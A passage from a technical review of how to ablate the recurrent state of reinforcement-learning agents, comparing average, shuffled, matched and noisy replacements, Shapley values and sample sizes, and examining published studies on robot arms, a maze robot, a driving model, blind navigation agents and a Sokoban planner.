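The conclusion depends on the choice of replacement. An experimenter who used the average or a matched state would conclude that this agent ignores its memory, while one who shuffled would conclude that the memory affects almost a quarter of its actions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the state's own, turns the score into $o-0.9\,\varepsilon$, which also changes 23% of the actions.

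The average and matched states agree only when we compare the agent's preferred action. If the agent draws its actions from a softmax, the average state makes its choices much less random. At $o=0.2$, the probability of the first action rises from 55% to 88%.

For comparison, suppose $h$ holds the previous observation, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the current one. The same weights now make good use of memory, as the earlier pole-balancing example showed. The table gives the share of steps on which each replacement changes the preferred action:

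| Replacement | $h$ is an exact copy | $h$ is the previous observation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 27% |
| Shuffled | 23% | 34% |
| Matched | 0% | 36% |

Matching separates the redundant state from the useful one most clearly, and shuffling least clearly. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains the difference for linear models fitted by least squares with two theorems. If an input has weight $\beta$, shuffling it raises the average squared error by $2\beta^2$ times the input's variance. Replacing it with a value drawn to match the other inputs raises the error by $2\beta^2$ times the variance that remains once those inputs are known.

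The same expressions give the average squared change in the agent's score. With $\beta=-9$, shuffling gives an average squared change of $2\times81=162$ in both columns. Matching gives 0 for the copy and about 3.2 for the previous observation, which is twice the leftover variance $U_h$.

### Which verdict is right?

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) argue that matching substantially understates the importance of correlated inputs, which they consider as serious a fault as the errors that shuffling causes. They worry that a correlation in the training data may later break. If the camera of the $10\,o-9\,h$ agent suddenly failed, the observation would no longer match the state, and the agent's behaviour would depend heavily on what the state contained. The 23% from shuffling is a rough forecast of the effect of such a failure.

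Zhu and Apley's own measure adds up the effects of many small changes to an input, each made close to real data. For a policy that adds its inputs' contributions, the measure equals the variance of each input's contribution, here $81$ for the state and $100$ for the observation. It describes how strongly the network's formula responds to the state. The matched result, which is zero, is the relevant one for judging whether memory affects behaviour under normal conditions.

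### Values the network never met in training

Replacing an input can break an agent even if the input was useless, because the network was never trained on the new combination of values. This is the most common objection to ablation. Lowe and colleagues raise it about deleting a message channel at test time.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They generated ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five inputs had equal weights. In one version of the data, the first two had a correlation of 0.9 and the others were independent. In small neural networks and random forests trained on 2,000 examples, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. In linear models trained on the same data, all the inputs ranked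 in the correct order.

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates pairs that rarely occur, such as a high first value with a low second one, and a flexible model's predictions for such pairs are largely arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Swapping in a whole recurrent state from another episode has the same effect, because the state and the observation, though both real, may never have occurred together.

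Swapping only some entries of the state is even riskier. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof that this can produce a state outside the network's natural range. Suppose the natural states all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. Some swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

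Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural state harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. For a softmax policy with a linear readout, for example, a change that raises every action's score equally doesn't change the action probabilities. The test can mislead when the unnatural state activates parts of the network that are normally inactive. The agent's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to how it normally works, or it may appear to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis through a mechanism the agent doesn't normally use.

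Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing is the damage from false information, which makes the network treat the situation as a different one, or as one unlike anything in its training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. For a policy, this would be

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,h_t),\;\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,a)\big)\Big]$$

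Gradient descent, usually starting from the average, is used to find the constant that does the least damage. No constant contains information about the current input, so any extra damage from another total replacement must be spoofing, which means giving the policy misleading input.

They ablated components of the language model GPT-2-small, one at a time, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using its average, and 17.7% as much as using a value from another input. Recurrent policies could well differ, but these figures are a good reason not to treat a large drop in performance after zeroing the state as proof that a policy relies on memory.

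Replacing the state with even the best constant can make the state seem to provide more information than it does. In the $10\,o-9\,h$ agent, any constant state leaves a score of $10\,o$ plus a constant, so none restores the original softmax probabilities. The state provides no information beyond the observation, but its negative weight keeps the score small.

The experimenter can check a replacement by measuring how far each altered pair of observation and state lies from the nearest logged pair, and comparing this with the typical distance between pairs from different normal episodes. Applying several replacements to the same agent also helps. If zeros ruin the agent but matched states do no harm, the zeros themselves probably caused the failure. If matched states do as much damage as the other replacements, spoofing is a less likely explanation.

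### Inputs that back each other up

A harmless ablation doesn't prove that an input is unused, because another input may be enough to produce the same actions. For two copies of the same signal, the more plausible weights are 0.6 on the observation and 0.4 on the state. Replacing the state with its average leaves a score of $0.6\,o$, and replacing the observation with its average leaves $0.4\,h$. Neither replacement changes the preferred action on any step, so both inputs appear useless when tested one at a time. Replacing both leaves a score of zero, and the agent no longer prefers any action.

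The same can happen within the state. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares removing a component with swapping in its value from a different input. The change in score depends on the component's level when it is removed and on the difference between the two inputs when it is swapped, and neither effect limits the other. Khemais proves that in some cases swapping any one component reverses the decision, but removing any one component never does.

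For instance, suppose a T-Maze agent goes up when the score $h_1+h_2-3$ is positive and down otherwise. Both entries are 4 when the treasure is up and 1 when it is down, so the scores are 5 and −1. Setting one entry to zero changes the scores to 1 and −2, and the agent still goes the correct way. But copying one entry from an "up" episode into a "down" episode gives $4+1-3=2$, so the agent wrongly goes up. Setting both entries to zero gives −3 in every episode, so the agent always goes down.

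Networks can also compensate more actively for an ablation. Khemais describes the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model change their behaviour to make up for an ablated attention layer. In the T-Maze example, adding two entries that carry the same message is enough to compensate, without any such change.

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, found a great deal of redundancy in a trained network. Their agent balanced a pole on a cart, using a policy network with 400 units in its first layer. They set 120 neighbouring units in that layer to zero at a time, shifting the block by ten units for each new test. None of the 29 tests affected the agent's ability to balance the pole. They suggest that an ablation may be harmless because the units contribute nothing or because other units carry the same information.

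The 29 groups cover the whole layer, and everything the agent observes has to pass through it. If the agent needs its observations to balance, the units can't all be useless, so at least some must be redundant. For the same reason, replacing a recurrent state one entry at a time may show no effect for any entry, even in an agent that depends on its memory.

The remedy is to replace the state alone, the observation alone, and both together. Here are the results of shuffled replacements for the two agents whose state copies the observation. When both inputs are replaced, the new values come from a single other moment, so they still match each other.

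| Inputs left intact | Usual action kept, weights 10 and −9 | Usual action kept, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Observation only | 77% | 81% |
| State only | 27% | 69% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The joint result can't be calculated from the two separate results. In the agent with weights 10 and −9, shuffling the observation produces a mean squared change in score of 200, and shuffling the state produces 162, but shuffling them together produces only 2. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of inputs jointly, though they would train a new model each time.

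### Shapley values

If a single number per input is necessary, Shapley values combine these tests. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that member joins, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Let $v$ be the probability that the agent takes its usual action when only the listed inputs are intact. With two inputs, the state's share is

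$$\phi_h=\tfrac12\big[v(h)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(o,h)-v(o)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the state when the observation is already gone, which would show whether the state acts as a backup for the observation. The second is the effect of replacing the state alone. For the agent with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the shares are about 0.31 for the observation and 0.19 for the state, which add up to the total gain of 0.5.

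*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies the method to trained policies and explains how the result depends on the replacement. Its main version replaces missing inputs with values sampled to be consistent with the known ones. In the paper's example, a self-driving car reads road signs that show a direction and a distance. On the car's usual route, either is enough to identify the correct turn, so each gets a share of 0.25.

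With matched replacements, both agents in the table would also get shares of 0.25 and 0.25. So would an agent whose readout had a weight of exactly zero on the state, because the state still predicts the action. Matched replacements measure the information an input carries about the behaviour, so they can't prove that the network uses the input. With shuffled replacements, an input that the network never uses always gets a share of zero.

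Unfortunately, a share of zero doesn't prove the reverse. For the weights 10 and −9, the average share of the state with shuffled replacements is

$$\phi_h=\tfrac12(0.27-0.50)+\tfrac12(1-0.77)=0$$

The state pushes the agent towards the wrong action when the observation is missing, and helps by the same amount when the observation is present. The four rows of the table are more informative than this one number.

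The computation needed for Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train additional networks to estimate the values instead of computing them all. Ha and Schmidhuber's 288 controller inputs would give $2^{288}$ subsets if treated separately, but grouping them into two blocks, the frame and the state, requires only four tests.

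### Single steps and whole episodes

When an altered agent chooses its own actions throughout an episode, small changes can accumulate. If a replacement changes 2% of actions at random, the chance that a 50-step episode contains no changed action is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. After the first change, the agent may encounter unfamiliar situations, and its return then also depends on how well it handles them. A fall in return therefore doesn't show how much the state mattered at a typical step.

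The experimenter should make two measurements. The first is $D$, the average difference in action probabilities between the original and substituted states. To measure it, the experimenter logs observations and states while the unaltered agent plays normal episodes, then recalculates the action probabilities at each logged step with a new state substituted. The altered actions never reach the environment, so errors can't build up. The second is $\Delta J$, the return lost when the altered agent plays complete episodes.

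Either result alone could be misleading. In Beechey and colleagues' driving example, the road sign at the first junction affects which way the car turns but not the return, because both routes are equally long. The earlier paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that testing a value estimate instead of the policy can also mislead. In a small grid where the best move is always north, one coordinate received a contribution of −0.5 to the estimated return, even though it affected neither the agent's moves nor its actual return. An ablation of an actor-critic agent should therefore measure the actor's output.

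Shapley values for return also measure something narrower than $\Delta J$. Beechey and colleagues (2025) remove the input only in one state of the environment and let the agent act normally everywhere else, which isolates the input's importance in that state. $\Delta J$ includes the combined effect of missing the input throughout the episode.

Replacing a recurrent state once and then letting the agent continue normally is also useful, because it shows whether the damage lasts. In the simple unit from earlier, $h_t=(1-u)h_{t-1}+u\,o_t$, with $u=0.5$ and the same observations afterwards, the error halves at every step, so only about 3% of it remains after five. In a T-Maze, erasing the treasure's direction halfway down the corridor does permanent damage, since the agent can't observe it again. Replacing the state at every step would harm both agents without revealing this difference.

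Matched replacements can be harder to find when the altered agent chooses its own actions, because it may reach observations with no close match in the logged episodes. The experimenter then has to use a poor match or none. The results should include the share of steps on which this happened.

### How much data a claim of "no effect" needs

A small or statistically insignificant change isn't enough to show that an agent ignores its state, since a test with too little data can give the same result even when the agent uses it. The experimenter should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

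If none of $n$ independent single-step tests shows a changed action, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of changed actions is about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 tests to rule out a rate above 1%. But consecutive steps of an episode are far from independent, so 300 steps from one episode provide much weaker evidence than one step from each of 300 episodes.

When the test uses whole episodes, the sample size needed depends on whether the claim is about one saved network or about agents trained in a certain way. Suppose the normal success rate is 90% and a change of 5 percentage points would matter. For one network, about 280 normal and 280 altered episodes give a 95% interval of ±5 points for the difference in success rate. This is the minimum, because the interval would stay within the 5-point margin only if the measured change were exactly zero.

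A claim about the training method needs several networks, trained from different random seeds. For each of $n$ seeds, the experimenter calculates the drop in success rate, and then reports

$$\bar d\;\pm\;t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average drop, $s$ is the standard deviation of the drops across seeds, and $t_{n-1}$ comes from the $t$ distribution (2.78 for five seeds and 2.26 for ten). If the true drops vary between networks with a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical intervals are:

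| Seeds | Episodes per seed, normal and altered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 of each | ±5.3 points |
| 5 | 2,000 of each | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | 200 of each | ±3.0 points |
| 20 | 200 of each | ±2.0 points |

Increasing the seeds from five to ten helps more than running ten times as many episodes. With these assumptions, ten seeds and 200 episodes of each kind (normal and altered) are a reasonable minimum. If the state has no effect, this design would show that about five times out of six. Starting both kinds of episode from the same initial conditions usually narrows the interval further.

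A result from Dai and colleagues shows why it's important to publish the drop for each seed. They trained five networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and tested each on 80 targets. In one version of the task, the success rate fell from 100% to 98.8% when the recurrent state was held at its average, which is about five failures in 400 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 0.4% to 2.9%. But if all five failures came from one network, the 95% interval for the average drop across seeds would be −2.2 to 4.7 points. The pooled success rate would be the same in both cases.

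A report of a null result might read: "Replacing the state with a matched state lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.8, ten seeds, 200 normal and 200 altered episodes per seed, margin ±5)." It should also give the one-step change in action probabilities and the result of running the same code on an agent known to need its memory, such as a trained T-Maze agent. If that agent still finds the treasure every time with a shuffled state, the replacement probably never reached the network.

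## What ablating the recurrent state has shown in trained agents

Dai and colleagues ran the most informative state ablation so far in their robot-arm study, because they applied the same test to eight groups of agents whose tasks and training differed in known ways. Each agent controlled one of two simulated arms and had to bring the arm's hand within 10 cm of a target. The Fetch arm takes commands for the position of its hand, and its targets lie on a table. The Jaco arm takes commands for the speed of each joint, and its targets can be anywhere in a block of space beside the robot.

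Every agent received a 64×64 colour image, and half of them also received the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints. These inputs passed through layers connected in series, ending in an LSTM and a linear output layer. PPO trained the network with a reward of 1 for reaching the target. Half of the agents trained with the simulator's normal visuals. The other half trained with domain randomisation, a technique for preparing robots for the real world, which here changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at every time step.

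Dai and colleagues ablated the recurrent state by holding the LSTM's hidden and cell states at their averages from normal test episodes. The averages must have replaced the state carried over from the previous step, because a constant LSTM output would have made the arm repeat one action whatever the target, and it could not then have reached nearly all the targets. Each group had five networks, and each network had 20 steps to reach each of 80 targets (Fetch) or 250 targets (Jaco).

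| Arm | Visuals in training | Joint readings | Normal success | Success with average state | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fixed | No | 1.000 | 0.988 ± 0.016 | 1.2 |
| Fetch | Fixed | Yes | 1.000 | 0.990 ± 0.012 | 1.0 |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 0.983 | 0.658 ± 0.106 | 32.5 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 0.997 | 0.838 ± 0.051 | 15.9 |
| Jaco | Fixed | No | 0.995 | 0.919 ± 0.032 | 7.6 |
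| Jaco | Fixed | Yes | 0.995 | 0.943 ± 0.022 | 5.2 |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 0.650 | 0.422 ± 0.083 | 22.8 |
| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 0.991 | 0.746 ± 0.060 | 24.5 |

The study doesn't define its ± values, but in the first two rows they fit standard deviations across the five networks. In the first row, the only split of the five failures that gives 0.016 is three in one network and two in another. The 95% interval for the average drop is then −0.9 to 3.4 points, which is within the five-point margin used as an example in the previous section. By that standard, the Fetch agents trained on fixed visuals didn't rely on their state for success. The Jaco agents trained on fixed visuals probably relied on theirs a little. Without joint readings, their interval is roughly 3 to 12 points.

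The Fetch agents relied far more on the image. When Dai and colleagues made the arm invisible, success fell to zero for both groups trained on fixed visuals, even though one group received joint readings and could tell the arm's position without seeing it. The researchers point out that an invisible arm is also unfamiliar to the agents, which may explain some of the failure.

Among the agents trained with randomised visuals, holding the recurrent state constant lowered success rates by between 16 and 33 percentage points. The drop in points understates how much the Jaco agents without joint readings depended on the state, because they succeeded only 65% of the time before the ablation. They lost about 35% of their successes, compared with 33% for the equivalent Fetch agents.

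Why would randomised visuals lead an agent to use its memory? A likely reason is that each frame becomes a less reliable guide to where the target is, while the target itself stays put, so combining several frames gives a better estimate. Suppose each frame gives the position with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the state keeps a running average, like the simplified recurrent unit from earlier with $u=0.5$. The variance of the error in $h_t$ settles at

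$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{1-(1/2)^2}\,\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

Even this very short memory removes two thirds of the error variance.

The normal success rates in the table match those the study reports for the simulator's default visuals. So the agents trained on randomised visuals apparently took the ablation test in plain scenes with steady colours, where averaging over frames should have been less useful. If so, they depended on a strategy they had learned in training that the test scenes may not have required. Repeating the ablation with randomised visuals would show whether they rely on the state even more when the colours keep changing. Dai and colleagues also trained agents whose visuals changed only between episodes, but the published ablation doesn't include them. Ablating those agents would help to separate the effect of flickering colours from the effect of variety.

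### Why untrained recurrent weights still worked

Dai and colleagues also took the best network from each group and replaced the trained weights of one layer at a time with that layer's weights from earlier in training, or from before training began. For nearly all the agents, restoring the LSTM's original random weights did little harm. They took this as a sign that training the recurrent connections was largely unnecessary. Yet some of the same kinds of agent did much worse when their recurrent state was held constant.

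The two results are compatible because an LSTM with random weights still has a memory. Its cell state follows

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

where $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the previous hidden state. Each gate is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum plus a bias. Dai and colleagues started all biases at zero, so the gates of the untrained layer are centred on 0.5. On average, the cell therefore keeps about half of its old content at each step and mixes in new content, much like the running average above. After three steps about an eighth of the old content is left. That is a short memory, but the test episodes lasted at most 20 steps and the agent could see the target throughout most of them.

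Resetting the weights leaves this fading memory in place, while holding the state constant removes it. The layers before and after the LSTM could have learned to use the memory the random weights provided. If so, the drift in the recurrent weights during training might not have mattered much.

The resetting test therefore shows whether an agent relies on its trained recurrent weights, while the state ablation shows whether it relies on the contents of its recurrent state. An experimenter who ran only the resetting test on the Fetch agents with randomised visuals might have wrongly concluded that they did not rely on recurrence. The one exception to the general pattern was the Jaco agent trained on randomised visuals without joint readings, which needed the trained weights in every layer.

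### Shuffling the sensors and weights of a maze robot

In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) shuffled parts of a network that steered a small simulated robot through a maze. On each trip, the robot made two left-or-right choices to reach one of four rewards, then returned to the start. Repeat visits earned nothing, so the robot could earn more by remembering where it had been.

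The network had 91 inputs (80 camera pixels, eight proximity sensors and three accelerometer readings), 50 recurrent neurons and two outputs for the wheels. An evolutionary algorithm chose its 7,150 weights over 200 generations by keeping and mutating the best of 50 candidates. The fitness score was the number of different rewards found, plus up to 1 for returning home after each visit, minus 0.2 for each repeat. The maximum was 5. Zou and colleagues took the best agent from each of five evolutionary runs and gave it 20 trials per test. In each test, they reshuffled one kind of sensor value or one set of weights at every time step.

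| What they shuffled | Fitness | Loss, as a share of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | – |
| Accelerometer readings | 3.49 | 20% |
| Proximity readings | 3.29 | 44% |
| Camera pixels | 3.21 | 54% |
| Recurrent weights | 2.95 | 86% |
| Input weights | 2.93 | 89% |
| Output weights | 2.84 | 100% |

All three weight tests had a statistically significant effect, and none of the sensor tests did. Zou and colleagues concluded that the dynamics of the recurrent network were the key to performance and that the robot didn't depend on any one type of sensor.

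The results support a weaker conclusion. The significance threshold was strict ($p<0.0017$) to allow for six comparisons. Shuffling the camera pixels lowered the fitness by 0.44, and the 95% intervals with and without shuffling (3.04 to 3.38 and 3.51 to 3.79) don't overlap. The robot still scored 2.84 when its output weights were reshuffled at every step. It had a built-in routine for steering away from walls, and doors closed behind it to stop it turning back, so it could apparently find rewards without much help from the network. The network therefore added only about 0.8 points, and shuffling the pixels removed over half of that.

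Shuffling the recurrent weights is also a poor test of memory. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the current sensor values and the other neurons' previous activity. When the recurrent weights are reshuffled at every step, the recurrent part of the sum becomes noise that masks the sensor values. A network that doesn't use memory could therefore also do badly in this test if it has leftover recurrent weights. Holding the neurons' previous activity at its average would remove the memory without adding noise.

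It isn't even clear from the scores that the intact robots remembered where they had been. The best agents during evolution took just under 3,500 steps to complete all four paths, or about 875 steps per path, and a trial lasted at most 5,000 steps. A robot that moved at that speed but chose its paths at random would complete about five of them, and would find an average of

$$4\,(1-0.75^5)\approx3.05$$

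different rewards. After adding 1 for returning home and subtracting about 0.4 for repeats, its fitness would be about 3.7, which is as good as the intact robots' average. Zou and colleagues did find that each agent preferred certain orders. For example, three of the five tended to go from path 4 to path 1. This is better evidence of memory than the fitness, though such a habit might require the robot to remember only its most recent path.

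### Adding noise to a driving model's past

*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) describes an ablation designed to test whether a network ignores its past. The network, MILE, learned to drive in a simulator by imitating 32 hours of an expert agent's driving, rather than from reward. The expert had learned by reinforcement learning, with access to a map of the surrounding traffic. MILE had only a front camera, its speed and a small route map.

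MILE was trained on sequences of 12 observations, covering 2.4 seconds, but it drove just as well when its recurrent state kept updating for a whole journey. The researchers considered whether the network had learned to ignore the past and drive from the current image alone, in which case adding noise to the past state should not harm its driving. They added Gaussian noise to that state while MILE drove through an unfamiliar town, and averaged the results over three runs.

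| Model | Driving score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| MILE, state runs for the whole journey | 62.1 | 7,532 |
| MILE, state rebuilt from the last 12 observations | 61.1 | 7,621 |
| MILE, noise added to the past state | 48.8 | 3,603 |
| Separate model trained on single images | 59.6 | 6,630 |

The noise cut total reward by 52%, which rules out the explanation that MILE discarded its past. The researchers also concluded that MILE actively uses past context, but the noise test alone can't establish that. Noise can disrupt a policy even when its state adds no information beyond the current observation, as it did for the earlier agent with weights of 10 and −9.

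The model that never had access to past observations scored only 12% lower than MILE, so most of the damage from the noise probably came from false information in the state rather than the loss of true information. The second row of the table shows that MILE got no measurable benefit from observations more than 2.4 seconds old.

A longer memory can even reduce performance. The researchers also trained versions of MILE with a much larger state, a grid instead of a single vector. All of these drove considerably worse when they carried the state through the whole journey than when they rebuilt it from the last 12 observations. An ablation that shortens such a network's memory would therefore raise its return, even though the network clearly relies on its state when it acts.

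### Cutting off old observations

Rebuilding the state from recent observations, as in MILE's second row, is the reset-and-replay test from the previous section. It can show how far back an agent's memory reaches, which a high score can't. R2D2, introduced by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, but that result alone doesn't show whether the agent was remembering a few frames or a few thousand.

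Kapturowski and colleagues also studied how stored recurrent states become stale. R2D2 learns from stored experience, and the recurrent states saved with it become outdated as the network's weights change. Replacement states taken from training logs could therefore be ones that the finished network would never produce. An experimenter can avoid this by replaying the logged observations through the finished network.

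*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LSTM agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, but it had no camera or collision sensor. It could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. In new houses, the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95% of episodes.

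Wijmans and colleagues then rebuilt the state at every step from only the last $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k=1$, the success rate was close to zero. Performance improved as $k$ increased, levelling off at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum episode length. The agent travels 89 metres on average in 1,000 steps.

The failure at $k=1$ makes sense. An agent that knows its position and the goal can head in the right direction, but it can't tell that it has hit a wall unless it remembers where it was a moment ago. That would explain why the agent needs two observations, but hardly why it needs 1,000. The longer memory presumably helps it avoid routes it has already found to be blocked.

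Some of the loss at small $k$ could occur because a state built from a few observations in the middle of a house is unfamiliar to the agent, which normally starts from zeros only at the beginning of an episode. To check this, Wijmans and colleagues trained new agents with a fixed limit on how many steps of history they could use. Even with 256 steps, the most they were able to train with, these agents didn't match the agents with unlimited memory. Unfamiliar states alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the original agents needed more than 256 steps.

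The researchers also copied an agent's final memory state, after it had reached its goal, into a second agent that then started the same journey. The second agent had the same design, and they had trained it with transplanted states. It scored 85% for route efficiency, compared with 63% for the first agent, on a scale where 100% means always taking the shortest possible route and failures count as zero.

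Only part of that 22-point gain came from the memory. In one control, the second agent started with a state of zeros, and in another, with the state of an untrained network that had been led along the same path. With the transplanted memory, the agent scored 13 points higher than in either control. Part of the remaining 9 points comes from the choice of episodes, since the second agent was tested only on journeys that the first had completed. Leaving out the first agent's failures would raise its figure from 63% to about 66%.

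The transplant shows that the state contains information about the house that a suitably trained agent can use. Because the second agent was itself trained to use this information, the transplant doesn't show that the first agent used it on its own journey. The test with limited history is more direct evidence about the first agent.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

All the tests so far replace or disturb the whole state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed particular contents of a state to see whether the agent's behaviour would change to match. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. The agent sees the whole 8×8 board, so the task doesn't require memory. Its network has three convolutional LSTM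 layers, whose cell states have the same 8×8 layout as the board. The network updates these states three times before each move. The researchers trained the agent on 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the agent's future moves from the cell state. For every square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, if at all. Its score for direction $k$ is $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the cell state at that square. The vectors $w_k$ suggest how to edit a plan, since adding $\alpha w_k$ to the cell state raises the score for direction $k$ by

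$$w_k^\top(g+\alpha w_k)-w_k^\top g=\alpha\,\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

Bush and colleagues found that by altering these representations, they could make the agent form and carry out plans they chose. If the agent ignored this part of its state, the edits would not have changed its moves.

This is stronger evidence than a fall in performance, because almost any damage to a network can lower its score, but damage is very unlikely to produce the specific route the experimenter picked. The earlier warning about unnatural states still applies, though, since the agent might never produce the edited state by itself.

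The result doesn't establish whether the agent relies on its recurrent state as memory. Because the network updates its state three times per move, the state also serves as working space for the current decision. The agent might carry its plan over from the previous move, or it might work out a new plan from the board each time. An experimenter could test which it does by setting the cell states to their averages at the start of each move, then letting the three updates run as usual. If the agent played as well as before, it would be using its recurrent state only for computation within each move.

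### Foraging agents without a state ablation

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that would be good candidates for a state ablation, though the published evidence for their memory comes from other methods. The agents live in a 96×96 grid and see only a 9×11 window around them. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out and recover slowly, so an agent has to move between several, and each episode takes place in a new arena. The researchers trained a 512-unit GRU network with PPO, using five random seeds.

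Versions trained without recurrence did much worse. In a later summary of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that agents without memory could not survive for long. This is good evidence that memory helps in this task, at least for agents of this type.

The recurrent agents' behaviour also suggests that they use memory. At the start of an episode they explore in loops that return to their starting point, and later they travel directly between patches they have found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at where each agent was heading 50 steps before it ate, and fitted a statistical model to predict which patch it would choose. The agents preferred patches where they had recently been and where they had seen more cows (their food), and avoided those where they had met more predators. A patch is often far outside the agent's window, so a memoryless agent probably could not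 make these choices.

A simpler habit could still look like memory of each patch in a model like this. For example, an agent that tends to stay in one region will often return to patches it visited recently. A direct test would be to let the agent finish exploring, then replace its state with one from a different arena. An agent that remembers its patches should then head towards places where the other arena had food.

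### Which differences can explain the use of memory?

The comparison between fixed and randomised visuals is the most convincing, because the arm, the network and the training algorithm stay the same. In all four pairs, the agents trained on randomised visuals lost more when the recurrent state was held constant, by an average of 20 points. This kind of randomisation probably led these agents to rely more on memory. The reason is less certain, because randomisation also made the tasks harder to learn, and the networks may differ in how well they tolerate an average state, which was the only replacement tested.

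In the same study, agents that received joint readings lost a smaller share of their successes than those that didn't in all four pairs, as one would expect if direct information about the arm's movement reduced the need to remember earlier frames. But with five networks per group, the intervals are wide. Even the largest difference, between 33% without joint readings and 16% with them for the Fetch agents with randomised visuals, could be partly due to chance.

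With fixed visuals, the Jaco agents lost 5 to 8 points and the Fetch agents lost about 1. This difference is harder to interpret. Jaco's commands set speeds, so information about the arm's current motion, which a single image doesn't show, may be more useful. However, the arms also differ in appearance, number of joints and target layout, any of which could be responsible.

Missing information clearly matters in the blind agents' task. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent of the same design in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same in every episode. This agent learned nearly perfect shortest paths and did not follow walls. Its current position gave it all the information it needed, so it should have had little use for a long memory. Wijmans and colleagues didn't report a limited-history test for this agent, which would show whether it also relied less on memory.

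Comparing the size of the effects across studies is much less useful. The Fetch agents trained on fixed visuals lost about 1% of their successes when their state was replaced with an average one, MILE lost half its reward when its state was replaced with noise, and the blind agents lost nearly all their performance when limited to a one-step history. These figures depend on the replacement and the measure of performance as well as on how much each agent relied on its state. We also can't tell whether one training method encourages more use of memory than the others. The arm agents learned by PPO, the maze robot by evolution and MILE by imitation, but each also had its own task and network.

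## Training again without the state, or with an untrained one

Part of the damage in an ablation can come from the replacement itself, because the network never learned to act without its usual state. A retraining control gives agents the chance to learn. The experimenter trains new agents from scratch, some with the state and some without it, and compares their returns:

$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[J(\text{trained with the state})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[J(\text{trained without it})\big]$$

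The averages are over random seeds, and the two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. $R$ measures whether having a state helps agents learn the task. It doesn't show whether a particular trained agent uses its state, and either can be true without the other.

The colour-storing agent from the first section uses a state that its task doesn't require. Replacing the state lowers the agent's score from 10 to 5, but a new agent trained without a state would follow the lamp and still score 10, so $R=0$.

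In an example of the opposite case, a prize is always behind door 7 of ten numbered doors. The agent gets one practice episode of ten tries, then settles on a policy. If its state records which doors it has tried, it skips them and always finds the prize. Without that state, it tries doors at random and never finds the prize in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of training runs. The state therefore helps agents learn, but every agent that found the prize goes straight to door 7 from then on, so replacing its state doesn't change what it does.

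$R$ can also differ from the task's need for memory, $G$, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose agents with a state fall short of the best policy by $e_1$ on average, and agents without one fall short of the best memoryless policy by $e_0$. Then

$$R=G-e_1+e_0$$

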